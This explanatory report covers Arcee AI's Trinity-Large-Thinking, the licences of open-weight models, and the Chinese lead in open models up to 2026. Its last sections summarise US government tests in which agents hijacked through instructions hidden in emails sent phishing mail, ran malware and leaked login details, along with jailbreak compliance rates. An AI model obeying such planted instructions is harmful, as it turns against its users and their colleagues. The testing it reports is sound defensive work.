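# Trinity-Large-Thinking as an American answer to Chinese open-weight AI models

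## Open-weight models and how the United States lost its lead in them

On 1 April 2026 Arcee AI, a San Francisco company of about 30 people, released Trinity-Large-Thinking, a large language model that anyone may download, run and alter. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, called it "on many axes" the strongest open model ever released outside China (*Trinity-Large-Thinking*, 2026). Its American origin was news because Chinese laboratories such as Qwen, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) dominated open models (The Decoder, *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, 2026). Two years earlier, the dominant developer had been Meta, an American company.

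### Weights, and how much a developer publishes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies bill by the token. Training adjusts numbers called parameters, which store what the model has learned. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware to hold them can run the model without its developer's help and train it further for their own purposes.

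An open-weight model is one whose developer offers the weights for download, usually on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send their text to the owner's service to get an answer. The owner can raise the price or withdraw the model, and customers' data has to leave their premises. A bank that downloads an open-weight model avoids these problems, but it has to buy or rent the machines to run it.

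Open weights alone do not make a model open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires a developer to publish the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, OLMo (from the American research institute Ai2) and Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI) passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. If the law forbids a developer to share some data, such as medical records, the developer may describe it instead. Some critics want all the data published, because without it nobody can fully reproduce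 the model.

The difference matters most to researchers, who can adapt a model with the weights alone but cannot trace a bias or an error back to the data and training choices that produced it. Arcee describes Trinity-Large-Thinking as open-weight.

### Terms for what is inside the model

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. In the second stage, called post-training, developers make the model useful by training it on examples of good answers, then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

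A reasoning model has learned in post-training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a command line. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, the model card (the documentation page published with the weights), includes a simple example. A customer gives an email address and asks to cancel a subscription. The model calls a tool that finds the account, reads the result, calls a second tool that cancels the subscription, and reports back. Each pass through this loop uses more tokens, so the price per token matters more for agents than for ordinary chat.

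Trinity-Large-Thinking is also a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the network into sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Arcee's model has 256 experts and uses four at a time, so only about 13 billion of its about 398 billion parameters are active for a given token. This reduces computation but not memory use, since any expert may be needed for the next token and all of them have to be loaded. A model like this can be cheap to run in a data centre but far too big for a laptop.

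### What Apache 2.0 permits and the Llama licence does not

A developer who publishes a model's weights can still restrict how people use them. Arcee released Trinity-Large-Thinking under Apache 2.0, a software licence from 2004 that imposes very few restrictions. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* grants everyone a free, perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, modify and distribute the work, along with a licence to any patents that the contributors' work would otherwise infringe. Anyone who distributes the work must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. They may sell their modified version or keep it secret. Anyone who sues over patents in the work loses the patent licence.

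The licence for Meta's Llama models is also free of charge and allows modification and commercial use, but with a good many exceptions. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs Meta's permission, which Meta may refuse. The clause goes back to Llama 2 in July 2023, when Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals. It affects only a handful of companies. Other terms reach everybody:

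- Anyone who distributes a product containing Llama must display the words "Built with Llama".
- Anyone who uses Llama, or text that Llama has written, to train another model and then distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama".
- Users must obey a separate policy, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which rules out military work and the operation of critical infrastructure, among much else. The policy also withholds Llama 4's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people and companies based in the European Union, though they may use other firms' products that contain them.
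- Meta may end the licence if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model.

The last item is probably the most serious for a business that plans to build on a model for years, because Apache 2.0 gives the licensor no comparable right to withdraw the work. The Open Source Initiative rejected Meta's description of Llama as open source for related reasons. Its *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* objected that the Llama 3 licences discriminate between users and restrict what they may use the model for.

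The drafters of Apache 2.0 had source code in mind and never mentioned weights or training data. In *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*, Arcee AI later gave this as its reason for moving the whole Trinity family to OpenMDW, another permissive licence. The Linux Foundation, which wrote OpenMDW for AI models, confirmed the move in August 2026. In *For Approval*, the foundation's Mike Dolan (2026) explained that OpenMDW covers weights, data, documents and code together and puts no conditions on a model's output. Users no longer have to mark their changes, but they forfeit the licence if they sue over copyright, not just over patents. Businesses may still use, alter and sell Trinity.

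### Llama as the default, and the arrival of DeepSeek

Despite its conditions, most open work in 2023 and 2024 started from Llama. *Towards American Truly Open Models*, which Ai2 researcher Nathan Lambert published in his newsletter Interconnects in August 2025, sets out the history. Meta released the first Llama in several sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and researchers adopted it partly because those sizes happened to fit on popular graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. Users downloaded the Llama 2 models about 60 million times, compared with 10 million for an early family from Qwen, the AI group of the Chinese company Alibaba, though the Qwen family had twice as many models. In the next generation, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 both passed 120 million downloads, and Llama led by only some 20 million.

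DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released the weights of a general model, V3, in December 2024 and of a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, along with a free chatbot app that soon topped the app-store rankings. In Lambert's judgement, DeepSeek was the first organisation since ChatGPT's debut to release a permissively licensed open model at the frontier of performance. Businesses and researchers who had assumed that the best models would always be closed had to reconsider.

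Commentators disagree about how big a leap this was. Some called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Tim Fist, in testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, thought the comparison misleading. He estimated that DeepSeek's models matched American ones from mid-2024 and so trailed the state of the art by about eight months. People used the DeepSeek app more than 800 million times in March 2025, compared with 5 billion uses of ChatGPT. Fist was more impressed that a Chinese company was giving the whole world models close to the frontier for free. Lambert agrees on that point, which also matters for Meta. Llama models now had to compete with DeepSeek at the top end and with Qwen at every smaller size, so it was no longer enough to be the best that anyone could download from an American company.

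### Llama 4 and Meta's retreat

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Maverick and Scout, on 5 April 2025. Users complained on social media that the models performed worse in practice than their published scores suggested.

The more serious accusation came from an anonymous post reproduced in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. Its writer, who claimed to have resigned over the matter, alleged that Meta's leadership had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into post-training. A model trained on a test's questions can score well on it without being any more capable. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, called the claim "simply not true". According to Digital Watch's *Meta’s AI benchmarking practices under scrutiny*, Al-Dahle attributed the uneven quality to differences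 in how cloud companies had set the models up.

The other accusation concerned LM Arena, a public ranking in which people compare the answers of two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Meta had entered a version of Maverick tuned for conversation, not the version it released. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the ranking's rules did not forbid this and that Meta had labelled the entry "experimental". But readers were not told that the score was for a different version from the one they could download. Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and was curious to see what developers would do with the open one.

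Later accounts support this second charge. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in a Financial Times interview published in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported. Fortune (2026) wrote that Meta had later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. Neither account supports the claim about training on test sets, which the anonymous post made and Meta denied.

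As a result, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization", LeCun said in the same interview, quoted in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026). Meta invested $15 billion in the start-up Scale AI and put its head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of AI. By July 2025, Meta was reportedly reconsidering its open approach and was rumoured to be discontinuing Llama. The company itself hinted that it might keep its most advanced models to itself, according to Data Phoenix. Its next major model, Muse Spark, did not appear until April 2026, a week after Trinity-Large-Thinking, and Meta returned to open weights only in October 2026.

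Developers were already moving from American to Chinese models. In the autumn of 2024, nearly half of the new adapted models on Hugging Face derived from Llama. By August 2025, on Lambert's figures, Llama's share was 15% and Qwen's was above 40%. Total downloads of the leading American and Chinese models had drawn level at about 300 million each, and the Chinese total was growing faster. These measures are rough, since people may download a model without using it, and *The ATOM Report* (2026), a later survey from Lambert's own project, describes the measurement of adoption as often opaque. Still, the fall in Llama's share from nearly half to 15% within a year is hard to attribute to noise.

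### The call for an "American DeepSeek"

On 4 July 2025, Nathan Lambert launched a plan to answer the Chinese models (Price, 2025, *Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models*). *The American DeepSeek Project*, published by Interconnects, called for a model at the scale of DeepSeek V3 and R1 within two years, with the performance of the best public models of mid-2025. The model would be fully open, with its data, training code and logs published as well as its weights. Lambert put the cost at $100 million to $500 million, most of it for computing. The writer Daniel Jeffries had also used the phrase "American DeepSeek" in a similar, earlier appeal, *How to Build an American DeepSeek and Why We Need It Now*.

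Lambert's main argument was that academics and start-ups develop new methods on whatever good model they can open up and alter, so the country that supplies the model gains influence over future research. American researchers were already using Qwen models for much of their work on reinforcement learning, then the most exciting topic in the field. Lambert also feared that the only alternative to a few closed American systems would be many Chinese ones.

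The security argument is weaker. Lambert noted that nobody can prove a Chinese model will never leave a vulnerability in the code it writes, though he thought such sabotage very unlikely in the near future. This uncertainty gives a cautious company a reason to prefer an American model, but it is not evidence of a fault in the Chinese ones. Lambert doubted that further training could settle the matter. The American company Perplexity had already tried to make R1 acceptable this way, and he thought the attempt had not really worked.

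A month later, on 4 August, the plan became the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. Lambert presented it as a campaign for others to sign and act on, with no fund or laboratory of its own. Executives, investors and academics endorsed it, according to a Washington Post passage quoted in Slashdot's *Initiative Seeks AI Lab to Build 'American Truly Open Models' (ATOM)*. The case for the project was that the United States had quickly lost its lead. In July 2024 Llama 3 had outperformed every open Chinese model, but by the launch Chinese organisations had made the top ten open models on LM Arena and the top three on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Lambert did not blame Meta for this. China had at least five laboratories releasing strong open models, while the United States was relying on one company, so a single poor release was enough to lose the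 lead.

ATOM's central request was for at least one American laboratory devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading-edge GPUs. Lambert preferred several such centres, so that one failure would not end the effort, but warned against spreading the money across many projects too small to train a leading model. Each centre would need between fifty and a few hundred people. The largest models should be mixtures of experts with roughly 200 to 600 billion parameters, the range of the leading open models of 2025. There should also be a family of smaller models, including one that could run on a phone. Lambert hoped that companies, philanthropists and government agencies would share the cost, and wanted the first frontier models within six to twelve months, between February and August 2026.

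## The Chinese lead by early 2026: Qwen, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and others

Chinese companies already led in open models when Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project in August 2025. By the end of March 2026, they had replaced most of the models that gave them that lead. The main developers were Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu AI (GLM), MiniMax, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and DeepSeek.

The table lists their leading models, all of them mixtures of experts. MiniMax has two rows because nobody could yet download its newest model when Arcee released Trinity-Large-Thinking on 1 April. The last column gives each model's score in February or March 2026 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of coding, science, tool use and factual knowledge.

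| Model | Developer | Released | Total / active parameters | Licence | Weights public on 1 April 2026? | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 671 billion / 37 billion | MIT | Yes | 42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 27 January 2026 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | Modified MIT | Yes | 47 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 11 February 2026 | 744 billion / 40 billion | MIT | Yes | 50 |
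| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 12 February 2026 | 230 billion / 10 billion | Modified MIT | Yes | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | 16 February 2026 | 397 billion / 17 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes | 45 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax | 18 March 2026 | 230 billion / 10 billion | Non-commercial | No (11 April) | 50 |

The Qwen model is the closest counterpart to Trinity-Large-Thinking. It is almost exactly the same size and has the same licence, and Alibaba released it six weeks earlier. It also accepts images and video, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026), while Arcee's model handles only text. So a company that wanted a model of about 400 billion parameters under an Apache licence could already use Qwen, if it did not mind using a Chinese model.

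The other licences vary more than their names suggest. The MIT licence is permissive and requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Moonshot added a condition that a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K2.5", according to licence text a reader quoted in the discussion thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. MiniMax also altered the MIT text for M2.5, and the European Open Source AI Index (2026) notes that the Open Source Initiative has not approved the altered version.

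MiniMax was much stricter with M2.7. At first it sold the model only through its own service. AI Productivity's *MiniMax M2.7, a Frontier-Class Reasoning Model, Is Going Open Weights* reports that the company confirmed four days after the launch that it would release the weights. NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) gives 11 April as the date they reached Hugging Face and lists the licence as "Modified MIT". However, the licence text posted on Hugging Face is headed "non-commercial license" and requires written authorisation from MiniMax for any commercial use.

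### Capability

GLM-5 was the first open-weight model to score 50 on the index, according to Zhipu AI's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026). The company's previous model, GLM-4.7, had scored 42. MiniMax also rose from 42 to 50, in about a month, and Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) found that M2.7 cost less than a third as much to run as GLM-5. Alibaba gained more, going from 29 with its previous open model to 45. With several companies improving this quickly, the scores a newcomer aimed to match could be out of date by the time it finished training.

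Human judgements on LM Arena agree with the index, with GLM-5 ranked first among open models for both text and code. Chinese open models overtook American ones there in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, and had extended their lead by January 2026, according to *The ATOM Report*. Lambert and his co-author Florian Brand add that China leads by less in capability than in adoption. They think a small advantage in quality can produce a large one in use, because most people who want an open model pick the best. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, however, Lambert pointed to GPT-OSS, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, as a sign that the United States could well have the smartest open models again in 2026.

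It is harder to say how close the Chinese models were to the best closed ones. Zhipu AI compared GLM-5 with closed models on eight benchmarks and judged it comparable on average to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and better than Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a conversation with Lambert from early March 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball said that the gap seemed to have widened and that American models were far ahead as coding agents. Ball, who used Chinese models fairly regularly, suspected that benchmarks failed to show this because developers aim for high scores on them. Neither account settles the question, since Zhipu AI was evaluating its own model and Ball was describing one user's experience.

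A combined score can also hide weaknesses that matter to a particular user. Qwen3.5 ranked third among open-weight models when it came out, but it was a poor source of facts. Artificial Analysis found that when it should have declined or admitted ignorance, it gave an answer anyway 88% of the time. It scored −32 on the company's test of factual reliability, compared with −11 for Kimi K2.5 and −1 for GLM-5. But GLM-5 used about 110 million tokens to complete the index, compared with about 86 million for Qwen3.5, a difference that matters to customers who pay by the token.

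### Downloads and adapted models

*The ATOM Report*, which tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, shows Chinese and American models roughly level in downloads in August 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had reached 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. American downloads had quadrupled in a year, but Chinese downloads had grown almost twelvefold.

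Qwen accounted for most of this. Its models had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama, which Qwen had passed only in September 2025. Its lead was even larger among new adaptations, 69% of which started from a Qwen model in February 2026, compared with 11% from Llama. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen by March, and Alibaba had more derivatives than Google and Meta combined.

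These totals are a poor guide to models as large as Trinity, because about three quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which can run on modest hardware. In February 2026 six small Qwen3 models had about 33 million downloads, as many as all models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and Moonshot combined. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek led with 47% of downloads.

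Lambert and Brand therefore devised the Relative Adoption Metric, which divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by the tenth-highest figure for models in the same size class at the same age. A score above 1 means that the model is keeping pace with the ten most popular in its class. GLM-5 scored an exceptional 20 after 30 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 despite its maker's fame. OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model, with about 120 billion parameters, scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, so American origin did not prevent adoption. There were too few American models that people wanted.

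*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found a much narrower Chinese lead. The study used Hugging Face's internal records on 851,000 models of every kind, including image and speech models, and counted at most one download per user per day. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, China had 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%. Unaffiliated individuals and international online communities together had well over half, largely because they repackage and adapt other developers' models.

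The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* covered the same research but reported very different numbers, with 44.2% for China, 27.9% for the United States and a far smaller share for individuals and communities. How downloads are attributed may explain part of the gap. If a volunteer compresses a Qwen model to fit on a laptop, a researcher can credit the downloads to the volunteer or to Alibaba, and Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid. Hugging Face's own figure for China was 41% for the year to March 2026. China leads in all these counts, but its margin ranges from one percentage point to more than sixteen.

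Automatic downloads can inflate the counts too. Automated software tests often fetch a small model, and every fetch can count as a download. Longpre and colleagues point out that vLLM, which many companies use to run language models, downloads a tiny, old Meta model for testing. Undercounting affects large models most. A cloud company may download GLM-5 once, keep a copy and serve thousands of customers from it. People in China can also get models from another site, ModelScope, and the Hugging Face figures do not include those downloads.

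### Use through OpenRouter

Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to hundreds of models, comes closer to actual use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter's records. Chinese open models' weekly share of tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13.0% over the year to November 2025, slightly below the 13.7% for open models from everywhere else. Closed models from outside China averaged 70%.

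DeepSeek led open developers over that period with 14.4 trillion tokens. Qwen had 5.6 trillion, Meta had 4.0 trillion, and MiniMax, Zhipu AI and Moonshot had about 1 trillion each. But the order was changing fast. KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage* reported in late February 2026 that MiniMax-M2.5, then only two weeks old, had processed 4.55 trillion tokens that month and Kimi K2.5 had processed 4.02 trillion. They were the two most-used models on the platform, ahead of every closed American model.

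*The ATOM Report* gives a much higher Chinese share, 72.7% in January 2026, because it leaves out closed models. Its source is OpenRouter's monthly list of the ten most-used open models. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August because no Llama model made the top ten, though people could still have been using Llama. The phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2% in January 2026 with a model released the month before. Switching between models on OpenRouter takes little effort, so a good, cheap new model can win a large share within weeks and may lose it just as quickly.

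OpenRouter's customers are not representative of all AI users. Longpre and colleagues considered the service as a source but decided against it, because its users and selection of models are limited and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. The data do not include a bank that runs Qwen on its own machines or a company that buys directly from OpenAI. Token counts also do not show how revenue is divided. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier research in which closed models had 80% of usage but 95% of revenue.

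The Chinese companies led on different measures. Zhipu AI had the highest-scoring model that anyone could download, Qwen had the most downloads and adaptations, and MiniMax and Moonshot had the most traffic on OpenRouter.

### Why Chinese companies give their weights away

The companies have explained their releases briefly and in idealistic terms. Zhipu AI said it released GLM-5 "to further advance the frontier of efficient, agentic general intelligence". Alibaba (2026) presented Qwen3.5 as a way for developers and businesses to build applications without a matching rise in their computing budgets. Analysts have looked for more commercial reasons.

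One advantage is having many users. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a feedback loop that begins when Chinese laboratories publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products. More people then adopt the models, the companies use that adoption to improve them, and the improved models attract more users. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* argues that raw performance was no longer enough by mid-2025, and that Chinese companies increasingly competed on the tools, applications and infrastructure around their models.

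DeepSeek's success also gave its competitors an example to follow. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent increased their releases eight- or ninefold. Baidu, MiniMax and Moonshot had previously preferred to keep their models closed.

Open publication also lets the companies build on one another's work. GLM-5 uses a technique from DeepSeek for handling long texts. A standard model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek's method picks out the earlier tokens that matter and skips the rest, which reduces this part of the computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. Zhipu AI added the method to a model it had already largely trained, using 20 billion tokens of further training, while DeepSeek had used more than 940 billion. American developers can copy the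 technique just as freely, so this advantage of openness isn't limited to Chinese companies.

A company can still earn income from a very large model after publishing its weights. Even in compressed form, GLM-5 needs at least eight NVIDIA H200 processors, so most customers pay Zhipu AI or another host to run it. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* calls it "mostly an API model", meaning that people use it through a paid service. Zhipu AI charged $3.20 per million tokens of output, about an eighth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6, and raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% in the week of the release. A free model that ranks well is also good publicity with both customers and investors. Zhipu AI's shares rose 34% on the day it released GLM-5. Moonshot was raising money at a valuation of $4.8 billion when it released Kimi K2.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi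 K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026).

Chinese companies may also release open models to support domestic chipmakers, since a popular model that runs well on Chinese chips gives customers a reason to buy them. Zhipu AI prepared GLM-5 to run on seven families of Chinese chips, including Huawei's, from the day of release. Hugging Face reports that Alibaba has invested in chips designed to run open models in Chinese data centres. It is unclear how much this motive influenced the decision to publish the weights, because a company could adapt a closed model to the same chips.

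Foreign demand also helps. Ball, who often speaks with foreign governments, told Lambert that many of them fear the US government could switch off the American closed models their public services rely on. It could not switch off a model they had downloaded, whether Chinese or American.

### Were the Chinese laboratories closing up?

When Arcee released Trinity-Large-Thinking, the technology news site VentureBeat presented it as filling a gap that Chinese companies were leaving. It wrote that these companies had started to return to proprietary models, with Alibaba and Zhipu AI shifting to business platforms and subscriptions. It added that the loss of key technical leads from the Qwen team had left a void at the high end of the open-weight market. This would have helped Arcee, because its strongest competitors would have been withdrawing just as it arrived.

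In the conversation with Ball in early March, Lambert referred to the "turmoil this week" at Qwen and was a little surprised by it. He had long expected a year in which many open-model efforts would die because they were too expensive and too similar. But he thought Qwen came closest to the right way of working, which was to try many small things and improve them with the models' users. The departures could well have harmed future Qwen models, but they could not leave an immediate gap, because Alibaba had released its largest Qwen3.5 model in mid-February and nobody could withdraw it.

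Alibaba kept some models closed, including its previous flagship, Qwen3-Max, which had more than a trillion parameters. But Alibaba claimed that the open Qwen3.5 beat Qwen3-Max on benchmarks, as VentureBeat reported in February. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Qwen3.5* (2026) that the new series began with one open-weight model and one proprietary one. The proprietary model, Qwen3.5-Plus, was a hosted version of the open one with built-in tools and room for longer texts, so Alibaba seems to be selling convenience on top of free weights. The complete family included eight open-weight models, the smallest with under a billion parameters, according to *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers*.

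The same is true of Zhipu AI. It sold subscriptions and raised their price, as VentureBeat said, but it had also just published the weights of the best open model in the world. VentureBeat's claim that developers lacked a current open model with more than 400 billion parameters was true only of American models. GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were all much larger.

MiniMax, which VentureBeat did not use, would have been a better example. The company held back the weights of M2.7 for more than three weeks and then prohibited commercial use without its permission, which makes the model close to closed for businesses. The cost of training gives other companies a reason to restrict their models too. Lambert doubted that anyone would keep giving models away once they cost closer to a trillion dollars than a hundred million, and he did not know who would pay for open ones instead.

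On 1 April 2026, then, the retreat was a plausible forecast supported by one good example. Four of the five companies still offered their leading open models for commercial use, two of them under the unmodified MIT licence and one under the licence Arcee used. Two months later MiniMax was again promising to publish the weights of its next model, and Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026) listed two Chinese models as the closest open competitors.

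## Why Arcee decided in 2025 to train an American model

For its first two years, Arcee AI adapted existing models and trained none from scratch. Mark McQuade, who had earlier worked on ways for Hugging Face to make money, started the company in 2023 to do this work for large organisations. Each customer supplied its data and a task, and Arcee gave an open-weight model further post-training to suit them. It mostly used Meta's Llama models and models from the French company Mistral.

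This business depended on other companies continuing to release good models. In a January 2026 Interconnects interview with Nathan Lambert, McQuade said that Meta had more or less abandoned open models and that Mistral had largely stopped releasing its own in full. The best replacements came from China. Arcee had used Qwen for some client work but stopped, Lucas Atkins said, because companies did not want Chinese models. In July 2025 Arcee went "all in" on training its own models.

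### From MergeKit to AFM-4.5B

Arcee's most popular software was MergeKit, a tool that combines several trained models into one. The company tried charging larger businesses for it, then realised that a customer's own researcher could rebuild it in a week, and went back to the original licence. Arcee also tried charging for AFM-4.5B, its first model trained from scratch. Companies with annual revenue above about $1.7 million had to buy a licence until Arcee switched the model to Apache 2.0. Atkins explained that Arcee's business was customising models and that nobody would care about the company without its free releases, which is also why Trinity is free.

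Arcee released AFM-4.5B in July 2025. It has 4.5 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as Trinity Large, and uses all of them for every token. Arcee trained it on about 8 trillion tokens with help from DatologyAI, an American start-up that selects and cleans training data. Arcee's *The Trinity Manifesto* calls the model a "can we do this at all" experiment.

Arcee's ambition grew quickly after that. On 30 July it announced new investment led by Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, and M12, Microsoft's venture fund. *Arcee AI Raises Strategic Round Led by Prosperity7 and M12* (McQuade, 2025) described the next large model as having 120 to 140 billion parameters. Atkins later recalled that the company had wanted a really big model as soon as AFM-4.5B was out. By 1 December, when Arcee published the manifesto and released two smaller Trinity models, Nano and Mini,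 it was training a model it described as having 420 billion parameters.

### The reasons Arcee gave

Atkins, who wrote the manifesto, gave three reasons for training from scratch, one of them technical. On some demanding tasks, further post-training brought smaller and smaller gains, and the remaining errors suggested that the base model lacked certain abilities. The manifesto gives no figures or examples for this. By itself, the technical reason supports finding a better base model, whoever made it. Atkins told Lambert that Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 responded far better to post-training than Llama 2 or Mistral 7B, because Alibaba had mixed post-training data into the later part of their main training. So Qwen might well have solved the technical problem if Arcee's customers had accepted it.

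Another reason was that buyers increasingly asked where a base model came from, what data its developer had used and which licences applied. Arcee could not answer these questions for a model it had only adapted. Finally, Atkins expected that within two years all meaningful AI applications would keep learning from their users, and thought their developers would need control of the whole training process.

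Arcee also had a commercial motive, according to the interview. McQuade did not want to compete directly with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which have far more money, and few American companies were releasing open weights. Atkins also preferred to depend on Arcee's own work, so that if the company failed, it would be because it had trained poor models rather than because somebody else had stopped publishing good ones.

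Atkins never wanted American origin to be the main selling point, since he expected people to choose the best model in the end. Some of Trinity's design also comes from Chinese models. In its manifesto, Arcee credits Qwen for part of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, and DeepSeek for the arrangement of the experts. Arcee's claim is that an American company trained the model in the United States on data prepared there.

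### Buyers who cannot use Chinese models

The best argument for American weights is that some customers aren't allowed to use Chinese ones. Atkins spoke of companies whose legal or compliance teams forbid anything from China, and these buyers have to follow the rule whether or not it is sensible. Lambert agreed that companies had turned Chinese models down, but Arcee has an interest in the claim, and neither McQuade nor Atkins said how many customers had refused them. Qwen's enormous download numbers suggest that many developers have no such rule.

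By late 2025, buyers who avoided Chinese open-weight models were giving up a good deal of coding performance. That November, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared several models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56.2% of the problems and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 54.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, solved 42.6%. GPT-OSS is a much smaller model, and it did better than both on one of the two cybersecurity tests. But a company that wanted an open-weight model to write software had good reason to want a stronger American one.

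The origin of training data matters to the same compliance teams. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the page where the American chipmaker offers that model to its customers, lists the training data as "Undisclosed", so a buyer cannot check whether Moonshot used personal records or text it had no right to use. Arcee promises better, but the manifesto describes Trinity Large's data only in outline, as half web text and half synthetic text (written by other models). Customers still have to rely on Arcee's word, though an American customer can more easily sue an American supplier. Anyone who wants to inspect the data would do better with Ai2's OLMo.

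### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

Buyers who are free to choose need some evidence that Chinese weights are riskier. The most widely reported evidence came on 30 September 2025, when CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the test, were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents running on the leading American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

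*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) explains that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service. So the weakness is in the weights, and a company that runs R1 on its own machines has it too. The attacker could be anyone who can email the company, and nothing in the result suggests that DeepSeek put the weakness there deliberately. Three of the four American models were closed, so the averages are a poor guide to how an American open-weight model such as Trinity would have done.

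A later test shows that not all Chinese models share the problem. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on Zhipu AI's newest model, using emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This test came in July 2026, a year after Arcee's decision, so a cautious buyer in 2025 had only the DeepSeek results to go on.

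CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals. With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters for a company that offers a chatbot to the public. It matters less in a choice between two sets of open weights because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether, as CAISI points out in the GLM-5.2 assessment.

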